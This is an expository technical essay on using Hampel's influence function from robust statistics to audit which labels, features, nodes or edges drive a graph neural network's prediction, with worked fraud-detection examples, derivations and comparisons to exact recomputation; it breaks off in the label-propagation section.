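# Hampel's influence function as a sensitivity audit for graph neural networks

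## Graph neural networks and Hampel's influence function

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made up of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). It predicts something about a node from its attributes and those of the nodes around it. Researchers have applied such models to citation networks, social networks, chemistry and text. The influence function is an older tool from robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. It measures how fast an estimate changes when a vanishingly small share of contamination enters the data at a single point.

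The question here is whether Hampel's tool can find the few nodes or edges whose change would flip a graph neural network's prediction.

A payment company might run such a network over its accounts, with an edge between any two accounts that have exchanged money. Suppose the model classifies one account as fraudulent, based partly on the account's own history and partly on the accounts it has dealt with. An investigator may want to know whether that classification depends on a single link. Exact recomputation would settle this by deleting the link and running the model again, with retraining if the weights may respond. This is practical for one link, but testing every link, label and node in a large graph takes a very large number of runs, and testing pairs of changes takes many more. An influence audit needs less computation. It computes derivatives once, multiplies each by the size of the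 change it represents, and ranks the labels, nodes or edges by the resulting first-order estimates.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) carried out the first study of deliberate attacks on graphs whose nodes carry attributes, and found that classification accuracy dropped significantly after a few alterations. It is less clear whether a derivative can identify which alterations would do this.

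### Classifying nodes from a few labels

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, set out the task in the form used below. The model receives the whole graph and the features of every node, but the labels of only a small subset, and must predict the rest. Because there are so few labels, each one has a considerable effect on the trained model. Their best-known test case, Cora, is a citation network of 2,708 papers with 5,429 links, seven subject classes and 1,433 features per paper, which record the words in it. They trained on 20 labels per class, 140 in all, or 5.2% of the nodes. On Pubmed, with 19,717 papers in three classes, the same rule gives 60 labels (0.3%), and on the knowledge graph NELL they used a single labelled example per class.

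Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), stacks layers of the form

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad S = \tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the input features $X$. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ adds an edge from each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of $\tilde A$. The weights $W^{(l)}$ come from training. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

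All the graph is in $S$, and it is easier to see what $S$ does one node at a time. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours, multiplying by $S$ replaces its row $h_i$ by

$$\frac{h_i}{d_i+1} + \sum_{j \text{ linked to } i} \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}.$$

This is only loosely a weighted average, because the weights need not add up to one. Suppose the suspicious account has three links. Its own row gets weight 1/4. The row of a partner account with no other links gets $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 2}$, about 0.35, while that of a marketplace with 99 links gets $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 100}$, or 0.05. The link to the partner therefore counts about seven times as much as the link to the marketplace.

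Kipf and Welling mostly used two layers, which gives the predictions $\mathrm{softmax}(S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)})$, where softmax turns each node's class scores into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right class, summed over the labelled nodes only. The two layers average twice, so a node's prediction can depend on anything within two steps of it.

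Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that the averaging did most of the work and the nonlinearity rather little. They removed the nonlinear functions between layers, at which point the weight matrices collapse into one matrix $\Theta$ and the model becomes

$$\hat Y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(S^K X\,\Theta\right).$$

They called this simple graph convolution (SGC). Because $S^K X$ contains no trained weights, it can be computed before training, which then reduces to ordinary multi-class logistic regression on averaged features. SGC's accuracy was comparable to a GCN's on many tasks. It is also attractive for an audit because logistic regression is a convex problem, the setting for which statisticians originally worked out influence calculations.

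Label propagation is simpler still because it has no trained weights. It predicts each unlabelled node's label as a weighted average of its neighbours' labels, and repeats this until the values are stable. Kipf and Welling used it as a baseline. It has a closed-form solution, so it is convenient for checking a computed derivative against the exact value.

### The margin

The margin is easier to differentiate than the predicted class, which stays constant under small changes and then jumps. The margin is the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, and the prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

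The fraud example shows the margin at work. Take an SGC with one round of averaging and two classes, fraudulent and legitimate. Each account then contributes a single number to the margin, its fraud score minus its legitimate score, multiplied by its weight in $S$. Let the suspicious account's own number be −1, so that on its own record it looks legitimate. The obscure partner has +2, the marketplace −4, and a third partner, which has three links, +1. The margin is

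$$0.25(-1) + 0.354(2) + 0.05(-4) + 0.25(1) \approx 0.51,$$

and the model flags the account. Without the link to the obscure partner the margin is about −0.28 and the flag disappears. Deleting either of the other two links leaves the account flagged. So the verdict depends on one edge, and an audit ought to put that edge at the top.

Subtracting the obscure partner's contribution of 0.71 from 0.51 gives −0.20, but the true figure is −0.28 because deleting the edge also lowered the account's degree from three to two, which raised the weight of every remaining contribution. The discrepancy is harmless here, but it would matter in a case closer to the decision boundary.

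Small margins are common enough to make a sensitivity audit worthwhile. For a two-layer GCN on Cora ML, a version of the Cora citation data, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) reports that deleting or inserting one edge was enough to change the prediction for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins. Current work still targets the margin. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives an attack on the gap between the true class and the runner-up. The attack splits into two factors, one for how strongly each attacked node propagates to the target and one for the direction in which the trained weights separate the two classes. On Cora, with direct attacks at a budget of 5, it flipped 23.0% of targets, compared with 19.5% for the method of Zügner and colleagues.

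### Hampel's definition

Hampel's starting point was to treat an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data. Write $F$ for that distribution and $T$ for the rule that turns it into a number, such as "take the mean". Write $\delta_x$ for the distribution that puts all its mass on the single value $x$. The influence function of $T$ at $F$ is then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

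The mixture $(1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x$ describes data in which a share $\varepsilon$ has the value $x$ and the rest follows $F$. The numerator is the resulting shift in the estimate. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives the shift per unit of contamination at $x$. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

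If $F$ has mean $\mu$, the mixture has mean $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x = \mu + \varepsilon(x-\mu)$. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function of the mean, $x - \mu$. Its magnitude grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$.

The median needs an implicit argument, which is worth following because fitted models use the same trick. Let $m$ be the median of $F$, let $f(m)$ be the density there, and let $m_\varepsilon$ be the median of the mixture. By definition half the mass of the mixture lies at or below $m_\varepsilon$:

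$$(1-\varepsilon)\,F(m_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}\{x \le m_\varepsilon\} = \tfrac12,$$

where $F(m_\varepsilon)$ is the share of the original data at or below $m_\varepsilon$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take $x$ different from $m$, differentiate both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. The result is $-\tfrac12 + f(m)\,m' + \mathbf{1}\{x \le m\} = 0$, where $m'$ is the rate at which the median moves. Solving for $m'$ gives

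$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(x-m)}{2 f(m)}.$$

Only the side on which $x$ falls makes a difference. For a standard normal distribution the value is about 1.25 in either direction, whether $x$ is 2 or 2,000. (Close to the centre the median is actually the more sensitive of the two, since a point half a standard deviation out moves the mean at a rate of only 0.5.)

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all possible $x$. It is infinite for the mean and $1/(2f(m))$ for the median. Hampel's school designed estimators to be as precise as possible subject to a cap on this sensitivity. An auditor takes the maximum only over points that are in the data or that somebody could plausibly add.

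### How far the tangent reaches

The influence function is a derivative, so it does not show where it stops being useful. Hampel recognized this problem from the start and addressed it with the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because moving one observation to infinity moves the mean to infinity too, however large the sample is. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, because an adversary must control half of the observations to move it arbitrarily far. Hampel introduced the concept in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971).

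The standard picture of how the influence function relates to the breakdown point comes from the 1986 textbook *Robust Statistics*, by Hampel, Ronchetti, Rousseeuw and Stahel. They plotted the estimate against the distance from the original distribution. The influence function is the tangent to that curve at distance zero, and the breakdown point is the distance to the curve's nearest singularity, where it goes to infinity. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) explained that the linear expansion had always needed some indication of the distance up to which it would be numerically useful, and that the nearest pole was the simplest idea available. As a rule of thumb, he added that the tangent seems very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and quite usable somewhat beyond half of it.

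We can check the rule on the median. The *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) gives the median's exact worst-case shift for a standard normal distribution with a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination, all on one side, as $\Phi^{-1}\big(1/(2(1-\varepsilon))\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The tangent approximation to this shift is $1.25\,\varepsilon$.

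| Share contaminated | Tangent's prediction | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 0.125 (a quarter of the breakdown point) | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| 0.25 (half of it) | 0.313 | 0.431 |
| 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.967 |
| 0.50 | 0.627 | unbounded |

At a quarter of the breakdown point the tangent is 13% too low, and at half of it 27% too low. "Very accurate" slightly overstates the accuracy here, but the errors are tolerable for a ranking. Beyond that point they grow quickly, and the tangent always underestimates the damage. The 1986 book presents the rule as empirical, at least for a common class of estimates of a distribution's centre, and does not guarantee the same proportions for a neural network.

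The mean has a breakdown point of 0, but its tangent is exact. For any fixed $x$, the shift $\varepsilon(x-\mu)$ is linear in $\varepsilon$, so the tangent gives the true shift for every $\varepsilon$. A low breakdown point means that a small amount of contamination can have unlimited effect if it is placed badly enough. The first-order estimate can still be accurate for a particular, known change, which is the kind an audit examines.

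### From an estimate to a fitted model

A trained classifier is also an estimate, with many numbers instead of one. Let $\theta$ stand for all its weights, let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training points, and let $L(z_i, \theta)$ be the loss on point $i$. Training picks the $\hat\theta$ that minimises the average loss. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to one point $z$, and call the new minimiser $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

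$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This has to remain true as $\varepsilon$ varies, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. Write $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the first term contributes $H$ times the rate of change of the weights, and the second contributes $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Hence

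$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The gradient is the point's push on the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights. The same push moves the weights further in directions that the other data constrain less, because the loss curves less there.

The chain rule extends the influence function from the model's parameters to a prediction, which is what an audit examines. If $M_v(\theta)$ is the margin of node $v$, its influence function with respect to the weight of point $z$ is $-\nabla M_v(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would push the prediction towards flipping.

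Each training point enters the average loss with weight $1/n$, so removing a point is the same as setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The first-order estimate of the effect is therefore the derivative times $-1/n$. Replacing a point with another, such as the same node with a corrected label, changes the weight of the old point by $-1/n$ and that of the new one by $+1/n$.

The influence function only approximates the effect of deleting an observation. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14 have a mean of 6, which minimises the average squared error. The influence of the value 14 is 14 − 6 = 8, so the estimated effect of deleting it is −8/5, or −1.6. The mean of the other four is 4, so the actual change is −2. For the mean, the exact effect is always $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so the estimate falls short by 20% with five observations and 0.7% with 140.

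Statisticians used case deletion to diagnose regressions well before machine learning researchers took an interest, but not all of them welcomed Hampel's function as its foundation. Cook (1986) objected that the influence curve depends on the true underlying distribution and that, although valuable for designing robust estimators, it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics that reweight individual cases. The objection is strong if the aim is to describe a population. An audit can avoid the problem by replacing $F$ with the observed data and differentiating with respect to a point's current weight, as the derivation above does. From here on, "influence function" is used in this narrower sense, to mean the derivative of an estimate, or of a quantity computed from it, with respect to the weight of one data point, taken at its current value.

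Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method into mainstream machine learning. Part of their contribution was to make it affordable. Forming and inverting $H$ directly takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $p$ weights, which is hopeless for a large network. But for a given prediction one can solve for $H^{-1}\nabla M_v$ once, without ever writing $H$ out, and then each training point costs a single dot product. (Koh and Liang worked with the loss on a test point; putting the margin in its place changes only the first gradient.)

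They also tested the estimates against actual retraining. For a logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, they picked a misclassified test image and retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. In a two-class version of the task, they showed that similarity between images is a poor substitute for the full formula. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula rated every training image with the same label as the test image as helpful, although many were harmful.

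That is encouraging for an audit of graph models, since SGC is also logistic regression. But the MNIST model had 55,000 training points and a GCN on Cora has 140, so deleting one label from Cora removes nearly 400 times as large a share of the training data.

### Conditions for the formula on a graph

The derivation assumed that the data points are separable, meaning that the total loss has one term per point and reweighting a point doesn't change the other terms. This holds for a node's label in an SGC or a GCN, but not for an edge. Deleting the link in the fraud example changed the degrees of two accounts, and therefore the averaged features of their remaining neighbours. If some of those accounts have labels, several terms of the loss change at once, and there is no single weight with respect to which the loss can be differentiated.

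It also assumed a loss with two derivatives, which logistic regression has. The ReLU in a GCN has a kink at zero, so an edit that moves a hidden unit's input across zero changes the slope used in the estimate.

Koh and Liang also assume that the average loss is strictly convex and that $\hat\theta$ is its true minimiser, so that $H$ has an inverse and training determines a single set of weights. On Cora, even SGC needs a penalty on large weights to meet this assumption, because it has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 weights and only 140 labels to determine them, which leaves the unpenalised loss flat in many directions. A nonlinear GCN is not guaranteed a unique minimum even with the penalty, and early stopping, which Kipf and Welling used, can end training before it reaches any minimum. For such models, Koh and Liang use a convex quadratic approximation of the loss around the point where training stopped.

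Finally, the influence function gives a linear approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes. Removing one of Cora's 140 training labels may or may not be a small enough change, depending on how many other labels constrain the same model weights. Deleting an edge reduces its weight to zero, which removes a third of the neighbourhood of a node with three links.

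## What counts as perturbing one data point in a graph

Hampel's definition assumes that the observations are independent draws from the contaminated distribution. This assumption makes sense for a collection of digit images, where altering one image does not affect the others.

A payment network does not fit this description. The company has only one graph, not a sample of graphs from a larger population, and the nodes in that graph are connected. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2025) explains that removing a node also removes its edges, which changes the representations of other nodes, so a single node enters several terms of the loss. The marketplace in the fraud example has 99 links, so deleting it changes the averaged features of at least 99 accounts.

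Even the share of contaminated data depends on whether we count nodes or entries of the adjacency matrix. Suppose 5 accounts out of 100 misreport all their links. Only 5% of the nodes are bad, but each one corrupts a row and a column of the matrix, so $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, of the entries are unreliable. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls node contamination a "completely new paradigm" for robust estimation, because the statistician has to locate a corrupted submatrix.

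One could treat the whole graph as a single observation. This works for a collection of many graphs, such as molecules, where Hampel's mixture applies to molecules instead of atoms. *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (2020) makes the same distinction between leaving out whole structures and leaving out points within one. *Robust Estimation for Dependent Binary Network Data* (2025) treats a single network as one observation, using the Ising model, in which every node has the value −1 or +1 and linked nodes tend to agree. The contaminated distribution gives a small probability to one assignment of values to all $N$ nodes, so there are only $2^N$ possible contamination points. The derivative exists, but it describes a small chance that the entire network takes some other state, while an auditor is interested in one account or one link in the network as it stands.

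The narrower definition adopted above, the derivative with respect to a data point's current weight, avoids part of the problem because it needs no population. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) bounds the error of approximations that are linear in the data weights, and the bounds hold whether the data are random or fixed. But an edge, unlike a label, has no loss term of its own to reweight, so the auditor has to choose what to vary instead. Statisticians faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when they extended influence functions to time series.

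### Contaminating a time series

In a time series, the effect of bad values depends on where they fall. *Time Series Data Contribution via Influence Functions* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the lag-one correlation, which measures how well each value predicts the next. It is the sum of the products of each value with the one after it, divided by the sum of the squares of all the values.

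Suppose $k$ of the values are replaced by a very large number $\xi$. If the replaced values are far apart, each one is multiplied only by ordinary neighbours, so the numerator grows in proportion to $\xi$ while the denominator grows like $k\xi^2$, and the correlation goes to 0. If they are consecutive, the numerator contains $k-1$ products equal to $\xi^2$, and the correlation goes to $(k-1)/k$. Five bad values can push the estimate towards 0 or 0.8, depending on whether they are spread out or consecutive. Hampel's mixture specifies only the bad value and its share of the data, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

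In *Infinitesimal Robustness for Autoregressive Processes*, Künsch (1984) studied models that predict each value from a weighted sum of the previous few. Künsch contaminated the joint distribution of several consecutive values and showed that the resulting small bias is the integral of an influence function over the contamination. This influence function is unique only up to an equivalence relation.

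Pairs of neighbouring values show why. Take a candidate influence function $\psi(x_1, x_2)$ and add $h(x_1) - h(x_2)$ to it, for any function $h$. In a stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, the first and second members of a pair have the same distribution, so the added terms cancel on average. Both versions give the same total bias for every permitted contamination but assign different influences to an individual pair. Künsch chose one natural version, the limiting influence of an additional observation given the previous ones. That choice relies on the order of time, and it does not carry over to graphs because their nodes have no such order.

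Martin and Yohai (1986), in *Influence Functionals for Time Series*, contaminated the observed series itself:

$$y_t = (1 - z_t)\,x_t + z_t\,w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the clean series, $w_t$ is a series of outliers, and $z_t$ is a random switch that equals 1 with probability approximately $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. The influence functional is the derivative of the estimate with respect to $\gamma$ at $\gamma = 0$. Independent switches give isolated outliers. Patches occur when a run of outliers begins with probability $q$ at each step and lasts for $k$ steps, so that $\gamma = kq$. Stockinger and Dutter's survey *Robust Time Series Analysis* associates isolated outliers with recording errors and patches with a brief malfunction of the recording instrument.

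The arrangement can even change the sign of the influence. Suppose the clean series has mean 0, variance 1 and lag-one correlation 0.5, while the outliers have mean 0, variance 9 and a covariance of 8.1 between neighbours. Least squares estimates the coefficient linking each value to the next as the mean of $y_t y_{t+1}$ divided by the mean of $y_t^2$. For small $\gamma$, two neighbouring values are both outliers with probability $\gamma(k-1)/k$, and exactly one of them is with probability $2\gamma/k$. The estimate is therefore approximately

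$$\frac{0.5\left(1 - \gamma\frac{k+1}{k}\right) + 8.1\,\gamma\,\frac{k-1}{k}}{1 + 8\gamma}.$$

Its derivative at $\gamma = 0$ is −5 for isolated outliers and about +2.7 for patches of ten. Contaminating 1% of the series would lower the coefficient by about 0.05 in the first case and raise it by 0.027 in the second. (Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Outlier Impact Characterization for Time Series Data*, give the general formula for this model, though they print it with the opposite sign.)

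Genton and de Luna (2000), in *Robust simulation-based estimation*, write the influence function in a form that covers all these cases. They differentiate the estimate along any family of distributions $F_\varepsilon$ that approaches $F$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Hampel's mixture is one such family and Martin and Yohai's switching process is another. Different families give different derivatives, so the definition has to specify the family.

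Zhang and colleagues point out that the switching process requires an assumed model of the outliers, whereas someone explaining a prediction has a particular observed pattern. The same drawback applies to an edge audit. The auditor knows the link between two accounts and the proposed edit, and needs a continuous path from the current graph to the edited one.

### Paths for labels, features, edges and nodes

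Let $t$ run from 0 (the current data) to 1 (the completed edit). The first-order estimate is the derivative at $t = 0$, since $t$ changes by 1 over the whole edit.

| Change | A possible path |
|---|---|
| Remove a label | Multiply the node's loss term by $1-t$ |
| Replace a label | Weight the loss under the old label by $1-t$ and under the new one by $t$ |
| Change features from $x$ to $x'$ | Use $(1-t)x + t x'$ |
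| Delete the edge $uv$ | Lower $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ together from 1 to 0 |
| Insert the edge $uv$ | Raise $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ together from 0 to 1 |
| Delete a node | Lower all its edges to 0, along with its loss term if it has a label |

The two label paths leave the graph alone, so the derivation for independent points still applies to a GCN or an SGC.

For features, we must also decide whether one data point is a whole row of the table or a single cell. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) derives a separate influence function for each kind of contamination. The difference is large on Cora, which has 1,433 features per paper. If one row in a thousand is corrupt, 99.9% of the papers are clean. If each cell is corrupt with probability one in a thousand, independently of the others, only 24% of the papers have a clean row. The path also passes through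 fractional feature values, although a word is either present in a paper or absent. The GCN formula accepts these values, so the derivative exists, but it describes the model's response to inputs unlike any real paper.

Fractional edges raise the same concern, but they make it possible to audit insertions. An absent edge has the value 0 in the adjacency matrix, and one can differentiate with respect to it as easily as with respect to an entry of 1. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to treat deletion and insertion in a single formula. Earlier graph influence functions handled only deletion. Cora has 5,429 links to delete but about 3.66 million absent pairs to insert, so exactly recomputing the effect of every possible edit takes far more computation for insertions.

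Deleting a node removes its loss term and alters representations elsewhere in the graph, and Kumar and Hemachandra add these two effects together. An auditor who wants to know only whether a label is wrong should leave the edges in place, because otherwise the estimate mixes the label's influence with that of the node's connections.

### Three neighbours and two answers

Take a node that averages three neighbours with labels 1, 1 and 0, so that its score for class 1 is 2/3. Give the edge to one of the 1s a weight $w$, currently equal to 1. If the average divides by the total edge weight, which amounts to recomputing the node's degree, the score is

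$$s(w) = \frac{w+1}{w+2}, \qquad s'(w) = \frac{1}{(w+2)^2},$$

and the derivative at $w = 1$ is 1/9. If the divisor stays at 3, the score is $(w+1)/3$ and the derivative is 1/3. Actually deleting the edge lowers the score by 1/6 with the degree recomputed and by 1/3 with the degree fixed. The same calculation for the edge to the 0 completes the comparison.

| Deleted edge | Degree | First-order estimate | Actual change in score |
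|---|---|---|---|
| To a 1 | Recomputed | −1/9 | −1/6 |
| To a 1 | Fixed | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| To the 0 | Recomputed | +2/9 | +1/3 |
| To the 0 | Fixed | 0 | 0 |

With the degree fixed, the score is linear in $w$, so the estimates are exact, but they describe an edit in which the neighbour sends nothing and still counts towards the divisor. Recomputing the degree gives estimates for the deletion that would actually happen, though they are a third too small. The choice of convention also reverses the ranking of the edges. The edge to the 0 is the most influential of the three when the degree is recomputed, but appears irrelevant when it is fixed.

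Part of this reversal comes from using the score for class 1 alone. The edge to the 0 supports the other class, and the margin includes that support, so deleting this edge with the degree fixed raises the margin by 1/3. Deleting an edge to a 1 brings the margin to zero under both conventions, because the divisor scales both classes' scores equally. In a deeper network the scaling can affect the outcome, because the next layer combines the node's row with other rows.

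A program that computes the matrix $S$ once and then differentiates with respect to its entries treats the degrees as constants, which is easy to do by accident. To match a GCN running on the edited graph, the program has to differentiate with respect to $A$ and recompute the degrees when computing $S$.

Two paths can also have the same start and end points but give different estimates. In the example with recomputed degrees, the straight path $w = 1 - t$ gives −1/9 for deleting an edge to a 1. Along the path $w = (1-t)^2$, the weight initially falls twice as fast, so the estimate is −2/9. A third path, $(1-t)\cdot\tfrac23 + t\cdot\tfrac12$, mixes the results before and after deletion. It gives the exact change, −1/6, but only because it already uses the result after deletion.

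Mixing can still be worthwhile when part of the calculation takes little computation to redo. Recomputing a few nodes' representations is much faster than retraining, so *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) treats removing an edge as replacing the affected training points with points that have new representations. Heo and colleagues combine two kinds of path in their formula. They estimate the change in the trained weights in a similar way, by comparing the loss on the original graph with the loss on the fully edited one, but use the derivative with respect to the edge weight for the direct change in the prediction.

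### Fixed weights and retrained weights

An edit can reach a prediction by two routes, because the graph is an input to both prediction and training. Write the margin of node $v$ as $M_v(\theta, A)$ and let $\hat\theta(t)$ be the weights that training would give on the graph $A(t)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dM_v}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial M_v}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{dA}{dt}}_{\text{fixed-weight effect}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta M_v^\top\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}}_{\text{retraining effect}}.$$

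Heo and colleagues derive this split for edge edits and note that earlier influence functions for graph networks covered only the second term. On Cora, they found the two terms comparable in size and only weakly correlated. Li, Zheng and colleagues had already used the same decomposition for time series, where an outlier both distorts the fitted model and serves as an input to later forecasts. In an autoregressive model, the direct term equals the difference in mean between outliers and clean values, multiplied by the sum of the coefficients. When the means are equal, this term is zero and outliers can affect the average forecast only through the fitted parameters.

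For some edits to a graph, one of the terms is zero. A training label affects a GCN's predictions only through the weights, so changing it has no fixed-weight effect. Label propagation has no weights, so the whole effect of changing a label is direct. In a two-layer GCN, an edge whose two ends are both more than two steps from every labelled node has no retraining effect, because no term of the training loss depends on it. That edge can still determine the prediction for a nearby unlabelled node. An edge far from a node can change that node's prediction only by changing the weights.

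The split needs more care for a whole edit than for a derivative. If $A'$ is the edited graph and $\hat\theta'$ the weights trained on it, the total change is

$$\big[M_v(\hat\theta, A') - M_v(\hat\theta, A)\big] + \big[M_v(\hat\theta', A') - M_v(\hat\theta, A')\big].$$

The second bracket compares the old and new weights on the edited graph. For example, suppose a model has one weight, and its margin is that weight times an averaged feature. An edit lowers the feature from 1 to 0.4, and retraining lowers the weight from 2 to 1.5, so the margin falls from 2 to 0.6. The fixed-weight effect is −1.2 and the retraining effect is −0.2, which add up to the correct change of −1.4. On the original graph, the same weight change would contribute −0.5, and the sum would be −1.7. A first-order estimate measures the weight change on the original graph, so it can miss the interaction between the edit and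 retraining even if each of its two terms is accurate on its own.

The effect an auditor should estimate depends on the decision being made. If the company wants to know how its deployed model would classify the account without a disputed link, the weights are fixed and only the first bracket matters. If it will remove the link from its records and retrain the model, it needs both brackets.

### How much the definition changes the ranking

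In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) specify influence by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the intervention on a training example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. They measured how much these choices alter influence rankings. Two methods can disagree because one approximates badly or because they estimate different quantities. To separate these causes, they varied one choice at a time and computed the quantities exactly where they could.

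Their main experiment used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a unique optimum. Each run used 20,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST for training and ranked 1,000 candidate training examples by their influence on each of 1,000 test images. They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 when agreement is no better than chance and −1 for reversed orders. They repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs.

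| Comparison | $\tau$, FashionMNIST | $\tau$, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss versus margin over the best other class | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Loss versus score of one class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| One gradient step versus five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One gradient step versus inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.408 means the two rankings order about 70% of pairs the same way. The choice of training process made the largest difference. Rankings based on one gradient step on an example were almost unrelated to rankings based on re-optimising the whole model, as represented by the inverse Hessian. The intervention mattered less in the logistic regression, where agreement between deleting an example and increasing its weight fell from 0.980 for a tiny increase to 0.771 for the largest. On CIFAR-10 the same comparison gave values near zero. That result is harder to interpret,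 because the network had not necessarily reached a minimum, and re-optimising it may move the weights whichever example changes.

The rankings by loss and by the log-odds of the correct class were identical. Li, Zhao and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever one measure is a strictly increasing function of the other, up to a change of sign. With two classes, the margin is the log-odds of the predicted class, so an auditor of the fraud model would get the same ranking from the margin as from the loss on that class. On Cora, which has seven classes, these rankings can differ because the loss depends on all the competing classes and the margin only on the strongest.

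The researchers kept the definition the same and tested only the linear approximation. Its agreement with the exact ranking fell as the change grew. For single gradient steps, agreement stayed high when the behaviour was a class score, which is linear in the weights of a logistic regression, but fell when the behaviour was the loss or the margin.

They also tested the choice of behaviour on the practical task of finding wrong labels among 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a fifth of which were mislabelled. No behaviour was best for every method. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, worked best with the score of the correct class. Removing the 10% of images it ranked most harmful and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points, compared with 1.06 points when it used the loss. An inverse-Hessian method found more of the wrong labels with the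 margin than with either alternative.

None of these experiments involved graphs, so the values of $\tau$ do not carry over to edge edits, but the method of comparison does. In a test of an edge audit of the suspicious account, the first-order estimate and the exact recomputation should use the same margin, treatment of degrees and decision about retraining. If an estimate with fixed weights disagrees with a full retraining, the difference may come from the change in weights rather than from the linear approximation.

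## Label propagation: exact for labels, approximate for edges

Label propagation has a closed-form solution and no weights to retrain, so an auditor can easily compare the first-order estimate with the exact effect of a change. The estimate is exact for label changes but only approximate for edge changes.

### The algorithm and its solution

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) describes label propagation as two repeated steps. In a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, every node first replaces its value with the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Then every labelled node returns to its own label. Without the second step, repeated averaging would gradually erase the labels. Once the values are stable, an unlabelled node's value is its score, and the prediction is class 1 if the score is above 0.5.

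To write this as an equation, let $W$ hold the edge weights, with 1 for an ordinary edge, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The matrix $L = D - W$ is the graph Laplacian. (It has nothing to do with the loss, which the previous sections also called $L$.) The subscripts $U$ and $L$ pick out the unlabelled and labelled nodes. When the values are stable, each unlabelled node's score times its total edge weight equals the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores:

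$$D_{UU}\,y_U = W_{UU}\,y_U + W_{UL}\,y_L.$$

Moving the first term on the right to the left gives $L_{UU}\,y_U = W_{UL}\,y_L$, and therefore

$$y_U = L_{UU}^{-1}\,W_{UL}\,y_L.$$

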